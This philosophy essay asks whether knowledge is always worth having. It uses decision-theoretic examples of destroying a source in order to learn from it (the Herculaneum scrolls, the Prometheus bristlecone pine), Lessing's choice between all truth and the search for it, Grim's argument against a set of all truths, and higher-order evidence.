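Suppose that each time she decides to learn another item, she has a 1% chance of dying before she learns it. She keeps credit for what she already knows, but gets neither the new item nor the answer. Opening the box now gives her 10 more units for certain. Waiting for one more item and then opening it gives her, on average, 0.99 × (next item + 10). Waiting therefore pays only while

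0.99 × (next item + 10) > 10,

which means that the next item has to be worth more than about 0.101. The eighth item is worth about 0.195, so she should wait for it. The ninth is worth about 0.098, so she should open the box after eight. Looking further ahead doesn't change this, because every later item is worth even less and the risk stays the same.

The table gives the average total for several plans, measured from the beginning.

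| Items learned before opening the box | Immortal | 1% risk of death per item |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 53.75 | 52.77 |
| 8 | 59.80 | 58.06 |
| 20 | just under 60 | 57.19 |
| 100 | just under 60 | 52.67 |
| Never opens it | 50 | 49.01 |

Opening the box one item too early or too late makes very little difference. If she opened it after nine items instead of eight, she would lose about 0.003 units on average. If she waited for 100 items, she would lose more than 5 units, almost entirely because she would probably die before getting to the answer.

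Any fixed risk, however small, gives her a best plan. At a 0.1% risk she should open the box after 12 items, and at 10% after five. Discounting the future has much the same effect. The more she values the answer, the sooner she should take it. If it were worth 100 units instead of 10, she should open the box after five items at the 1% risk, because she would have much more to lose by dying first.

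But she has a best plan only if the risk stays high enough. If medicine improved so quickly that her risk of death fell by three-quarters with each item while the value of each item only halved, then from some point on, waiting for one more item would always be worth the risk, and she would again have no best plan.

### When the other knowledge has no limit

All of this depends on the ceiling of 50. Suppose instead that she is immortal and every new item is worth 5 units. If she opens the box after n items, she gets 5n + 10, which is finite however long she waits. If she never opens it, her total grows without limit. Judged by the total alone, she does have a best plan: leave the box shut. If she had to open it eventually but could choose the year, she would be like the man who can choose any lifespan. She could rank the years, but there would be no ceiling to get close to.

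The total value of her discoveries can grow without limit even if each is worth less than the last. If they are worth 25 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the total grows very slowly but eventually passes any number. Both this list and the other one start with 25 and 12.5, so after two years she couldn't tell from her discoveries whether she should open the box one day or leave it shut for good.

The risk of death means she should treat these two endless supplies differently. If she has a 1% risk of dying per item, she should open the box after 247 items on the slowly shrinking list. If every item is worth 5, waiting is always better, since 0.99 × 15 = 14.85, and she will probably die with the box unopened. In that case, she should open it only if she gets some warning. If a doctor tells her she has time for three more discoveries, her list becomes finite and she can keep the answer for last.

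### Is the preference at fault?

The immortal woman with the halving list has no best plan, but her preferences pass the tests of coherence. She ranks the plans by their totals, so her ranking has no circles and stays the same as the years go by. If she plans to open the box in year 20 and then wishes she had chosen year 21, she preferred year 21 all along, so she hasn't changed her mind as the present-biased sailor does. And she could carry out any of the plans she ranks.

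She can't leave the answer for last on an endless list, because there is no year by which she will have learned everything else, just as there is no largest prime. If she wants the answer last, her wish fails the test that its object could exist. She can give up that condition and still want the answer.

One might object that her preferences leave her open to exploitation, as the stamp collector's do. Suppose a dealer charges her half the value of the next discovery each time she keeps the box shut for another year. Each payment is worth making if she will open the box later. But if she pays forever, she keeps only 25 of her 50 units and never gets the answer. Opening the box after three items would have left her with about 32. The dealer can therefore exploit her even though her ranking contains no circle.

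*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* concludes from cases like this that money-pump arguments are invalid if none of the proposed solutions works. Arntzenius and colleagues make the narrower claim that Dutch book arguments have no force in infinite cases. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look good but together guarantee a loss. Their claim seems the safer one to extend to money pumps, because the stamp collector loses her 30 cents in three swaps, so her loss doesn't depend on infinity.

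Requiring a best option would also rule out preferences that nobody finds suspicious. Meacham imagines a person who may name any whole number and receive that many dollars. She wants as much money as possible, but she could always have named a larger number. If lacking a best option made the woman with the box incoherent, it would make this person incoherent too, just for preferring more money to less.

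## Scrolls and trees destroyed in order to be read

People have made real choices like the one facing the imaginary woman with the box. From the eighteenth century on, scholars broke open carbonised scrolls from the Roman town of Herculaneum to read what they could. In 1964, a geographer had a very old pine in Nevada cut down so he could count its rings. These are only partial cases of a knowledge-ending answer, because the people who used up one source of knowledge went on learning from others. Researchers have since found a way to read the scrolls without opening them, which gives some idea of what the earlier scholars could have gained by waiting.

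### The Herculaneum scrolls

Vesuvius buried Herculaneum in AD 79 and turned the library of one villa into charcoal. *Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus* (Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the only large library to survive from classical antiquity. None of the works that scholars have identified in it so far survives in any other source, so anyone who ruined a roll may well have ruined the only copy of its text.

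Charred papyrus tends to crumble when unrolled. To read scrolls charred by Vesuvius, scholars tried methods including weights, chemicals, gases and pulverisation, which often damaged or destroyed the scrolls (Kolirin, 2026, *Papyrus scroll burnt to a crisp during Vesuvius eruption deciphered*). They still recovered extraordinary texts from the opened rolls, especially by followers of the philosopher Epicurus.

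Attempts to open the roll catalogued as PHerc. 1667 reduced it from 4.9 to 2 cm across and from 14 grams to about 6. Someone tried in the nineteenth century and failed. A conservator, A. Fackelmann, tried again in November 1969 and gave up. In the 1980s, others used a technique called the Oslo method to take ten fragments off the outside. They could make out a few isolated letters, but overlapping layers hid any continuous text, and they classified the roll as unreadable.

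In June 2026, Angelotti and colleagues announced that they had read what was left of the scroll while it was still rolled up. They scanned it with X-rays at a synchrotron in Grenoble, traced the papyrus through its 31 turns in the 3D image, and flattened it on a computer. Most of the library's scribes used carbon-based ink, and the papyrus is now carbon too, so the writing hardly shows up in a scan. The team therefore used a machine-learning model to look for traces of ink in patches about 0.6 mm wide. The patches are far too small to hold a word, so the model is less likely to fill gaps with plausible text.

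Nine papyrologists then transcribed the lower parts of 22 columns of a work on ethics, probably by a Stoic. In one passage, the writer warns that "we will inquire into something, but we will not grasp it" if we depart from our own nature. The writer's name is unknown, and the title may have been in the upper part of the roll, which is lost. The paper dates the roll to the late third or early second century BC. Vesuvius Challenge, the prize competition behind the research, gives only the second century in its announcement, *We read an entire scroll* (2026).

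The competition started in 2023. In February 2024, CNN (2024) reported its first full passages, more than 2,000 characters from a single scroll. In 2025, researchers read the title of a still-rolled scroll for the first time. It was *On Vices*, Book 1, by the Epicurean philosopher Philodemus. The 2026 paper adds the title of another scroll, his *On Gods*, Book 8. Scholars had previously identified only the first book under that title, so the new find showed that the work had at least eight. Vesuvius Challenge's *A New $1M Grand Prize for 2027* reports about 140 columns from the scroll that produced the 2024 passages, and a virtual unwrapping of the bottom 70% of *On Vices*.

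The collection still has 659 inventory numbers for unopened material. Of these, 179 may be complete or nearly complete scrolls, with perhaps 21,000 to 36,000 columns of writing. The method probably won't work on some of them, because it still has trouble with tightly compressed layers and faint ink. It also takes a lot of manual work, about 25 hours for each turn of PHerc. 1667 and roughly 775 hours in all. The competition is offering $1 million to a team that can do another complete scroll with no more than eight hours of it.

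### The tree called Prometheus

Donald Currey, a graduate student in geography at the University of North Carolina, was studying past glaciers in the south-western United States. Bristlecone pines grew on the features he wanted to date, and a ridge of glacial debris must be at least as old as the trees standing on it. Currey (1965), in *An Ancient Bristlecone Pine Stand in Eastern Nevada*, explains that he cored or sectioned older trees to help date these features and to get a possible record of the local climate. Coring removes a thin rod of wood and does little harm, but sectioning means cutting the tree down.

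In the summer of 1964, Currey had a tree on Wheeler Peak that local mountaineers called Prometheus cut down with the permission of the United States Forest Service. The National Park Service's *The Prometheus Story* collects several incompatible explanations: his borer broke off in the tree, the borer was too short, he didn't know how to core such a large tree, or he wanted a full cross-section. According to High Country News' *Why a scientist cut down the oldest living tree*, Currey wrote in his own paper that the tree's growth form made it impossible to date by coring, and that he wanted to refute the claim that the oldest living trees grew only in California's White Mountains.

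The tree had 4,862 rings. Bristlecones can fail to grow a ring in a harsh year, so its estimated age is about 4,900 years. That made it the oldest tree anyone had dated, just ahead of a Californian one at 4,847. The Park Service adds that a tree of 5,065 years beat the record in 2012, but this is doubtful. According to *OLDLIST, a database of old trees*, a researcher named Tom Harlan reported a living tree of 5,062 years in 2010, but nobody has been able to find the core he dated. The database no longer lists that tree, so Prometheus seems to hold the record again.

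Currey concluded that scientists would have to re-examine their hypothesis about where bristlecones live longest, and that the stand made it possible to date a sequence of glacial events. The Park Service says the tree also contributed to radiocarbon dating and the study of past climates.

Felling the tree did much less damage to knowledge than opening PHerc. 1667 did. The rings it had already grown survive, and visitors to Great Basin National Park can count them on a slab. Science lost a living specimen and the rings the tree had yet to grow. According to High Country News, it might have lived another thousand years on a strip of living bark five inches wide. But the trees around it are recording many of the summers those rings would have recorded. On that account, most of the anger was about the death of the oldest known living thing. Someone could share that anger and still think that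 Currey had gained far more knowledge than he destroyed.

### Why free information never hurts

*On the Principle of Total Evidence*, a 1967 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, gives a well-known proof that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Someone about to break open a scroll might be tempted to cite it.

Suppose a library can afford to study one of two sealed rolls. Roll A is certain to yield 10 units of knowledge. Roll B will yield 30 if its scribe used ink containing lead, and nothing otherwise. The librarian thinks there is a 30% chance of lead, so B is worth 9 on average and she would choose A. Now somebody offers her a free test for lead. If it finds lead, she switches to B, and if it doesn't, she stays with A. Her average rises from 10 to

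0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = 16.

Tests like this may be useful in practice. Live Science's *New trick could reveal text on 2,000-year-old scrolls* describes a September 2026 study in which researchers wrote on modern papyrus in leaded ink, charred it, and read some of the writing with X-rays. They suggest checking the real scrolls for lead first.

Good's theorem says that the librarian's average could not have fallen. Write EU(a) for the expected utility of an act a, meaning its average value given what she believes now. Write EU(a | e) for its expected utility once she has seen a result e, and P(e) for the probability of that result. Let a\* be the act she would choose without the test. After any result, a\* is still available, so the best act open to her is at least as good as a\*:

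max EU(a | e) ≥ EU(a\* | e).

Multiplying both sides by P(e) and adding up over all the possible results turns the left side into the value of taking the test and then choosing. The right side becomes EU(a\*), because averaging the value of one fixed act over everything she might see gives the value it had before she saw anything. Taking the test is therefore worth at least as much as skipping it, and strictly more if she might see a result that makes some other act better than a\*.

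The proof assumes that she revises her probabilities by the standard rule for new evidence, and then chooses the act with the highest expected utility by the same values she has now. The present-biased sailor fails the requirement about values, since he can foresee that he will choose by different ones when he reaches the island. The proof also assumes that looking doesn't change the facts she is looking into. Finally, the information must be free, meaning that getting it costs no money and leaves every act available and worth as much as before.

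Opening a roll by hand breaks this last condition, even if it costs no money. The proof depends on a\* still being available after she looks. But a\* may be "leave the roll sealed until there is a gentler way to read it", and she can't do that once the roll is in pieces. Opening the box breaks the condition too, but it removes every later chance to learn rather than just one. So Good's theorem doesn't support the always-acquire reading if that reading is meant to cover answers that make further knowledge impossible.

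### What it is worth to wait

Economists have studied the same problem in land development. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher compared developing a natural area with preserving it, when development is irreversible and better information about the area's value may arrive later. They found that preservation has extra value, even for someone who doesn't mind risk, because it leaves the decision open until more is known. They called this *quasi-option value*. In the same year, Claude Henry showed that people who replace uncertain future values with their averages make irreversible decisions too readily.

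Suppose that opening a roll by hand now yields 10 units of knowledge. If a scholar waits, there is a 20% chance that somebody invents a method that yields 80. If nobody does, she can still open it by hand and get 10. Waiting is worth

0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 10 = 24.

Opening it now therefore costs her 14 units on average, although all she sees is a gain of 10.

Of those 14 units, 8 are quasi-option value, the part that comes from being able to decide later. If she had to decide today, she could commit to opening the roll by hand and get 10, or commit to using the new method or nothing and get 0.2 × 80 = 16 on average. Leaving both possibilities open gives her an average of 24, which is 8 more than the better commitment.

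Those extra units can decide the matter when the new method is unlikely to succeed. At a 10% chance, committing to it is worth only 8, so a scholar who compares fixed plans would see no reason to wait for it. But if she waits and then decides, the expected value is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 10 = 17. She can therefore have good reason to wait for a better method even if she thinks one is unlikely.

### When the scroll is decaying

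Waiting is less attractive if the roll is falling apart. Suppose it loses a fraction d of its value during the wait, whichever way she reads it. Waiting is then worth 24 × (1 − d), which is less than 10 if d is more than 7/12, or about 58%. The formula is the same if d is the chance that a fire destroys the roll. The table shows the largest loss at which she should still wait, for different chances of a better method.

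| Chance of a method worth 80 | Value of waiting if nothing decays | Open now if the expected loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.7 | 6.5% |
| 5% | 13.5 | 26% |
| 10% | 17 | 41% |
| 20% | 24 | 58% |
| 50% | 45 | 78% |

These limits also apply year by year. If the method has a 1% chance of arriving each year, she should keep waiting as long as the roll loses less than about 6.5% of its remaining value each year. The method will almost certainly arrive eventually, and then she can stop waiting, unlike the immortal woman who never opens her box.

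The Herculaneum rolls were probably well within the limit. They had been underground for nearly 1,700 years when they were found, and almost three centuries later some were still in good enough condition to be read with scanners. Once they were above ground, the main threat to them seems to have been scholars' attempts to read them.

But it doesn't follow that the eighteenth-century scholars made a mistake. The method took about 270 years to arrive, and X-rays were unknown for more than half of that time. A scholar who cared about what she herself would know had nothing to gain from a method that came long after her death, and if she enjoyed finding things out more than having the results, she had even more reason to open the roll herself. Suppose instead that she cared about what anybody would ever know and was certain that the method would come in 270 years. If she discounted future knowledge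 at 1% a year, the 80 units would be worth about 5.4 to her, and she should still have opened the roll. Leaving it alone would have made sense only if her discount rate was below about 0.8% a year.

The case against the people who opened PHerc. 1667 in the 1980s is stronger. Their method was poor, and a better one turned out to be about 40 years away. They couldn't have known that, but the roll had already survived two failed attempts, and they had little reason to think it would get worse if they put it back in its drawer.

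### Opening a few to read the rest

The example assumes that the better method is equally likely to arrive whatever the scholar does, but at Herculaneum it depended on earlier attempts to open scrolls. To train their model to detect ink in scans, Angelotti and colleagues needed papyrus with ink in known places. They used fragments of three papyri that those earlier attempts had exposed. They photographed the writing in infrared, matched the photographs to scans of the same fragments, and trained the model on the pairs. The model then detected the first traces of ink in PHerc. 1667 and in *On Gods* before they had trained it on either scroll.

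So some of the damage helped to make the gentler method possible. Suppose a library has 100 rolls, and the chance of a better method is 5% if nobody opens any by hand but 20% if somebody opens three. If the library opens none now, its collection is worth 100 × 13.5 = 1,350 on average. If it opens three, the average total is 30 + 97 × 24 = 2,358. If it opens all 100, it gets 1,000. The best of these policies is to sacrifice a few rolls and then stop, and refusing on principle to damage any would yield much less knowledge.

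That justifies opening a few rolls but not hundreds, which wouldn't help to train a model much more than a few good ones would, at least if the few include the different kinds of ink. Researchers may also be able to avoid opening any. The charred modern scroll with the leaded ink was meant partly for developing algorithms without risking real scrolls.

### Coherent but premature

Destroying something to learn from it is premature if the evidence available at the time gives reason to expect more knowledge from waiting. A premature act can still be coherent. A scholar who opens a scroll because she thinks there will never be a better method can pass all three tests of coherence. If she overlooks good evidence that a better method is coming, she is wrong about the facts, like the sailor who believes the Sirens.

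She can also accept that the chance is 20% and still coherently open the roll. If she discounts at 10% a year and would have to wait ten years, the 24 units are worth only about 9.3 to her. At 3% a year, it would take a 30-year wait to have the same effect. Someone who doesn't discount would call both choices premature, but not incoherent.

Whether Currey acted too soon depends on which story about the borer is true. If it broke or was too short, he could have come back with another the following year. A tree that had stood for nearly 4,900 years would almost certainly have survived one more winter, so he would have lost very little knowledge by waiting and might have learned most of what he wanted without killing the tree. If the tree's shape really made coring impossible, another borer would not have helped. He could still have waited for a new technique, or tried to date the ridge from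 other trees in the grove, but then the delay would have meant a real loss.

The woman with the milder box can't hope for a gentler method in the same way, because knowing the answer disables her however she gets it.

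## Lessing's choice between all truth and the search for truth

The box and the song stop people from learning while there is still plenty to learn. An answer could also end learning by covering everything. Gotthold Ephraim Lessing, the eighteenth-century German playwright and critic, imagined turning down such an answer from God.

The passage comes from *Eine Duplik* (*A rejoinder*, 1778). Lessing had published parts of an attack on Christianity by Hermann Samuel Reimarus, without naming him. One part argued that nobody should believe in the resurrection, because the Gospels contradict each other about it. A clergyman, Johann Heinrich Ress, replied that they don't. Lessing disagreed with both men. He thought the Gospels did contradict each other, but the resurrection could still have happened. If Livy and Polybius disagree about the details of a battle, nobody concludes that there was no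 battle.

Lessing writes that someone who argues for a falsehood with good intentions, intelligence and modesty is worth far more than someone who defends the truth out of prejudice and abuses his opponents. He thinks a person's worth comes from his honest effort to reach the truth, not from the truth he has or thinks he has. Searching for truth makes his powers grow, while possessing it makes him "ruhig, träge, stolz" (calm, lazy, proud). Lessing then imagines that God holds all truth in his right hand and, in his left, only the ever-active drive towards truth, on the condition that Lessing will err "immer und ewig" (always and forever). Lessing humbly chooses the left hand and says that pure truth is for God alone (German text in *Lessings Philosophie*, ed. Paul Lorentz, 1909).

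### What each hand offers

The condition about error could mean that Lessing will never be free of mistakes or that he will be wrong every time. On the second reading, he couldn't believe the condition, because he would then be right about something. The table shows what each hand offers to people who value different things.

| What the chooser values | Right hand | Left hand, if sometimes wrong | Left hand, if always wrong |
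|---|---|---|---|
| Having truth | All of it | More and more | None |
| Gaining truth | One enormous gain | Gains without end | None |
| Searching for truth | No search | Endless search | Endless search |

Someone who values having truth should take the right hand. It contains everything Lessing could learn from the left, and he would get it sooner, whereas the sailor who steers for the Sirens gives up discoveries he would have made later. If Lessing lives equally long either way, the right hand is therefore better under all three accounting rules and at any discount rate.

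Someone who values gaining truth should choose all truth if she cares how much she gains. If she loves each separate discovery, she might choose the search instead, provided that she will sometimes be right. Only someone who values the search itself has a reason to choose it even if it never succeeds.

So "all knowledge is good" doesn't support Lessing's choice on any of its three readings. The more-is-better and always-acquire readings both imply that he should choose all truth. The each-item reading lets him refuse it, but only if something other than knowledge outweighs all the truths he gives up. For Lessing, the growth of a person's powers does, and it comes from searching for truth rather than having it.

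The condition that Lessing will always err also keeps the two choices distinct if there are only finitely many truths. If he never made a mistake, he would eventually find them all and have what the right hand offers. If there are infinitely many truths and he finds them one at a time, the search will never end, with or without error.

Lessing's complaint that possessing the truth makes people lazy seems fair when applied to theologians who think they have the truth and stop looking. It is less convincing about someone who has all of it. Laziness is a fault in an inquirer because there is more to find out, and this person has nothing left to discover. Lessing's point that searching for truth expands our powers is better, but someone who knew every fact could still expand his powers by learning to play the violin.

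Lessing later described a case in which having the answer does no harm. The course handout *Lessing, Gotthold Ephraim* reprints parts of his *The Education of the Human Race* (1780), in which he compares revealed truths to the results that an arithmetic teacher gives pupils in advance to guide their calculations. Pupils who were content with the results would never learn to calculate, but the others can use them and still do the work. He also asks why he shouldn't return to life as often as he can acquire new knowledge and skills, since all eternity is his. This suggests he wanted his search to succeed, at least some of the time.

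### Does every answer end an inquiry?

It may seem odd to love a search and not want it to finish. In *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, Friedman describes people as inquirers who want to know things like where their keys are and how life began. She calls the norms for inquiring well "zetetic", from the Greek for seeking.

In *Zetetic Epistemology*, Friedman (2020) gives an example in which she walks along a waterfront and wonders why everyone calls their boat "S.S." something. She drops the question because she is busy with her walk. A week later she wins a boat and has to name it, so she searches online and learns that the letters stand for "steam screw", a kind of steamship. Her boat is a canoe, so she decides against the prefix.

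Inquiry in this story is partly an attitude and partly an activity. According to the book chapter *Inquiry*, Friedman thinks that inquiring into a question means having a questioning attitude towards it, whatever one's body is doing. But in *the interrogative structure of inquiry*, Friedman also stresses that inquiring is something people do, often with a mixture of thought and bodily action. The woman in the story is curious on the waterfront but does almost nothing about it until a week later. Once she knows what "S.S." stands for, she should stop wondering about it under Friedman's proposed norm against wondering about what one already knows.

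Friedman's critics think that an inquirer who already knows the answer may still have reason to continue. Archer (2021), in *The Aim of Inquiry*, argues that inquiry into a question aims not at knowledge but at improving one's epistemic standing, roughly how good a position one is in to answer the question. On this view, Friedman could sensibly check a second website if that would put her in a better position, even if she already knew the answer from the first. Someone who received all truth from God as ordinary, less than certain knowledge could also go on checking it. If the gift came with complete certainty and understanding, nothing would be left to improve, so even Archer's view would give the recipient no reason to continue.

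So on both views, an answer can end the inquiry into its question, although the views may differ on how good the answer has to be. Inquiry is therefore no more self-defeating than hunger, which also ends when it is satisfied. An inquirer can want an answer to each question she takes up without wanting to run out of questions.

For someone who values having the truth, ending all inquiry at once differs from answering one question only in how much truth she gains. If she values the search instead, the difference depends on how many questions there are. If there are 1,000, each answer uses up a thousandth of her supply, and by taking the right hand she would only finish sooner. If there are infinitely many, taking the right hand differs in kind from answering questions one at a time, because she could answer one every day and still have as many left as before.

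### A Utopia with nothing left to discover

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits imagines a Utopia in which machines supply everything people need and all scientific inquiry is finished. His hero, the Grasshopper from Aesop's fable, argues that Utopians would have nothing left to do except play games, and that this would be the ideal life. Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer, for example, wants the ball in the hole but won't carry it there by hand.

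A Utopian who longs to be a scientist can therefore treat science as a game. He works out an answer for himself even though he could look it up, as people do crosswords without turning to the solution. This gives him the growth in his powers that Lessing prized, but it adds nothing to what anyone else knows. The Grasshopper himself suspects that most people would find life not worth living if they couldn't believe they were doing something useful, such as supporting a family or developing a scientific theory.

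That worry is about being useful, though, and doesn't show that complete knowledge would be bad to have. Suits's Utopians also lack complete knowledge in the sense that God offers it in Lessing's choice. All the answers are recorded, but no one has to read them. Someone who already knew every answer could not play at discovering them. Crosswords would be pointless for him, and so would poker, because he would know everyone's cards. He could still play golf, since knowing exactly where the ball should go wouldn't give him the skill to hit it there, but he would know his score before he started.

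He would still have music, friends and the view from the clubhouse. Most people care about enough other things to find such a life worth living, even if they missed being surprised. It would be the best possible life for a follower of Herillus, who cares only about knowledge, but would contain nothing of value to someone who cared only about inquiry.

Suits's version is also better than what God offers in either hand. If all truth were in a library, Lessing could search for as long as he liked and look up whatever he couldn't work out. The library would let him have the truth without giving up the search, as the ropes let Odysseus hear the Sirens and survive.

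### Grim's argument that there is no set of all truths

So far it has been assumed that God could hold all truth in one hand. The philosopher Patrick Grim argues that there is no set of all truths, and therefore that no being could know everything. Plantinga and Grim debated the argument in a published exchange. It goes as follows:

1. Suppose that there is a set of all truths, and call it T.
2. Choose any truth, such as "Paris is in France". Every subset of T either contains this truth or doesn't, and whichever is the case is itself a truth about that subset.
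3. Each subset has its own truth of this kind, so there are at least as many truths as there are subsets of T.
4. By a theorem of the mathematician Georg Cantor, every set has more subsets than members.
5. So there are more truths than T has members, and T leaves some out. But T was supposed to contain them all.

Beall (2000), in *A neglected response to the Grim result*, also gives a version that doesn't need Paris. For each subset of T, there is the truth that it is a subset of T, which again gives at least one truth per subset.

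Cantor's theorem is easy to check for small sets. A set of three truths has eight subsets, since each truth can be in or out and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The theorem also holds for infinite sets, and its proof applies to T as follows. Call the truth from step 2 about a subset its *label*. Let D be the set of all labels that are not in the subsets they label. D is a subset of T, so it has a label too. If D contains its own label, that label is in the subset it labels, so it shouldn't be in D. If D doesn't contain its own label, that label meets the condition for being in D, so it should be in D. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so T can't exist.

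Alvin Plantinga's main reply is to ask why omniscience needs a set of all truths. A being is omniscient if, for every proposition, it knows whether that proposition is true. This definition covers every proposition without collecting them into a set. Mathematicians similarly say that every set has a power set (the set of all its subsets), although standard set theory has no set of all sets.

Grim answers that a similar problem arises even if we don't mention sets, and he doubts that anyone can coherently speak about all propositions. But his own position is then hard to state, because the claim that nothing can be said about all propositions seems to be about all of them. In *Grim, Omniscience, and Cantor's Theorem*, Lembke (2012) draws on Plantinga's criticisms and concludes that Grim's argument is self-referentially incoherent.

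The argument seems to show that, in standard set theory, there is no set of all truths. It is less clear that this makes complete knowledge impossible. A person who wants to know everything wants the answer to every question, and it would be strange to tell her she can't have all the answers because they don't form a set.

### If nobody can know everything

Suppose that Grim is right anyway. Then the wish for complete knowledge has no possible object, and it fails the third test of coherence in the same way as the wish to know the largest prime. Lessing's own preference passes the test, because he chooses the search for truth, and a life of searching could certainly exist. But he would be wrong to think that pure truth is for God alone, since God couldn't have all of it either.

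Grim's argument doesn't affect the wish to know any given truth. It shows that every set of truths leaves something out, but no single truth has to be missing from all of them. If T omits a truth, we can add it, and the larger set will then omit another. Similarly, there is no largest whole number, but we can count to any particular one. Grim's argument doesn't show that any particular truth is unknowable, though some are for other reasons.

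Suppose Lessing wanted only the answer to every question that anyone could ever ask in German. Apart from some paradoxical sentences, nothing in Grim's argument prevents God's right hand from holding all these answers. German sentences can be arranged in a single endless list, with the shortest first and those of equal length in alphabetical order. An infinite set has too many subsets to fit on any such list, so most of them have no description in German, and step 2 doesn't give a German sentence about each one. The truths left out would be ones that Lessing could never ask about, so he would have the same reasons to refuse the offer.

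## Facts that undermine the knowledge of whoever learns them

A single fact might end a person's learning by giving her reason to distrust everything she works out afterwards, whereas God's offer to Lessing would end his by leaving nothing to learn. A woman who learns that a drug has been impairing her memory and reasoning for years seems to be in this position. But it isn't clear that she can know this, because she has to take in the news with the same memory and reasoning.

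### A drug in the coffee

Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, imagines a milder drug that ruins only people's ability to solve logic puzzles. The 80% of people it affects feel normal but almost always get the wrong answer. A volunteer for an experiment on the drug drinks a coffee and tries a practice question. He has to work out what follows if all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull. He is sure that Ferdinand is not a bull. Then the experimenters tell him that the drug was in the coffee.

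Christensen thinks the volunteer should become much less confident, even if he is immune. The volunteer's answer still follows from the puzzle, and a friend who also knows about the coffee can go on accepting it. But the volunteer can't argue that he must be immune because his answer is plainly right, since people who aren't immune would say the same. Philosophers call the news about the coffee *higher-order evidence*. It is evidence about how well he has reasoned rather than about the bulls in the puzzle, and because of it he has to set aside a reason that is in fact perfectly good.

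If he is immune to the drug in his coffee, he loses knowledge only because he learns that he was given it. Before he heard the news, he knew that Ferdinand was not a bull. Afterwards he knows what was in his coffee, but he no longer knows that Ferdinand was not a bull.

Someone who cares only about how much he knows might therefore prefer not to be told. Suppose the volunteer has to do ten puzzles alone. If nobody tells him about the coffee, he has a 20% chance of being immune and getting them all right, so on average he will know two of the answers. If he is told, he will know one fact about the coffee and none of the answers. He would also avoid about eight confident mistakes, which most people would think is worth more than two answers, but avoiding mistakes doesn't matter to someone who cares only about how much he knows. Good's theorem about free information doesn't apply here, because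 it concerns a choice between acts, and the volunteer can't choose to stay confident just because he would know more that way.

Philosophers disagree about whether learning that your reasoning may be impaired should make you less confident in its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes a pilot, Aisha, who correctly works out that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, and that pilots at that altitude get such calculations right only half the time. "Level-splitters" say she should stay confident about the fuel while believing that her evidence probably doesn't support that confidence. "Steadfasters" say she should dismiss the warning. If either group is right, Aisha can still know that she has enough fuel.

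Sophie Horowitz objects that level-splitting would let Aisha reason the same way on every flight. Aisha would build up a record of calculations that she believed were all correct, and could conclude from it that the altitude had never affected her. That conclusion seems absurd.

But Christensen's side has a problem too. Suppose someone accepts the principle that such warnings should lower her confidence, and then hears that she was drugged when she thought about that principle. The principle then implies that she should doubt the principle itself. But if she gives it up, she also gives up her reason for doubting it. Adam Elga would exempt the principle from this kind of doubt. Christensen thinks she should keep following it even while she doubts it.

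### When the warning comes from the faulty faculty

The volunteer can know about the coffee because he doesn't need to be good at logic puzzles to understand what the experimenters tell him. Suppose that instead of telling him, they give him a logic puzzle whose solution shows whether they drugged him. He works through it and concludes that they did. If he believes this, he seems to have no reason to trust the reasoning that led him to it.

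Elga (2025) shows in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability* that a conclusion can undermine its own evidence without defeating itself. In his example, you swallow a pill from a bottle that you think contains aspirin. You then read the label, which says the pills are Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions on pill bottles. If you believe the label, you have reason to think you can't read labels.

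Your conclusion should depend on what you knew beforehand. If you were certain that you would see those words only if you had taken Labelscramble, you should conclude that you have taken it. You only need to know that you wouldn't be having this experience otherwise, so you don't have to trust your eyes. The hallucinated label is correct by luck.

Suppose instead that you had considered 50 strange possibilities, including Labelscramble, other hallucinogens, a mislabelled bottle and failing eyesight. You gave each a probability of 0.1%, and each was equally likely to make you see those words, which you would almost never see if nothing were wrong. You should then be nearly certain that something is wrong, but give Labelscramble only about a 2% chance.

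The label can even be evidence that you haven't taken the drug. If Labelscramble replaces the text with 100 random characters, you will almost always see gibberish, so a readable description of a real drug is far more likely to come from a mislabelled bottle.

The volunteer's puzzle works in a similar way. Suppose the experimenters drug half of the coffees, sober people always solve the puzzle, and anyone the drug affects always gets it wrong. Sober people and people affected by the drug will then both answer "no". Only someone who drank the drug and is immune to it will answer "yes". The volunteer's "yes" therefore proves that he drank the drug and that it isn't working.

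His friend can accept this proof, and so can he if he worked it out before drinking the coffee. If he thinks of it only afterwards, he is using the kind of logical reasoning that the drug ruins. To rely on his conclusion, he needs support from something the drug can't have affected, such as the experimenters' word, his friend or his own earlier thinking.

The woman whose drug scrambles all her thinking has no such support, because she needs her memory and reasoning to make sense of a letter from her doctor. As the drug affects more of her thinking, she becomes less able to know what it is doing to her.

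Suppose that on Monday, while a woman is sober, her doctor tells her that from Tuesday onwards a drug will ruin every new conclusion she draws but leave her old memories alone. She can know this on Monday, still know it on Tuesday, and never learn anything again. If she turns out to be immune to the drug, only the warning will have stopped her from learning.

### Plantinga on naturalism and evolution

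Some philosophers think that whole theories of the world have this effect on the people who believe them. Alvin Plantinga, who defended omniscience against Grim, makes this case against naturalism, roughly the view that there is no God or anything like God. In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, he argues that naturalism combined with evolution is self-defeating. Merricks (2002), in *Conditional Probability and Defeat*, outlines the argument in steps like these:

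1. If naturalism and evolution are both true, the probability that a person's cognitive faculties are reliable is low, or nobody can tell what it is.
2. This gives someone who accepts both theories a *defeater* for the belief that her own faculties are reliable, meaning a reason to give it up.
3. Nothing defeats that defeater.
4. So she also has a defeater for all her other beliefs, including naturalism.

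The first step is based on the idea that natural selection acts on what animals do, regardless of what they believe. If the content of their beliefs did not affect their behaviour, selection would seem to have no way to favour true beliefs.

Law (2012), in *Naturalism, Evolution and True Belief*, replies that selection could favour true beliefs even then, if there are conceptual links between belief and behaviour. For example, believing that there is water to the south might partly consist in tending to walk south when thirsty. An animal that walks towards water when thirsty would then have a true belief about where the water is, whatever causes its movement. This reply is more reassuring about beliefs about water than about metaphysical beliefs such as naturalism.

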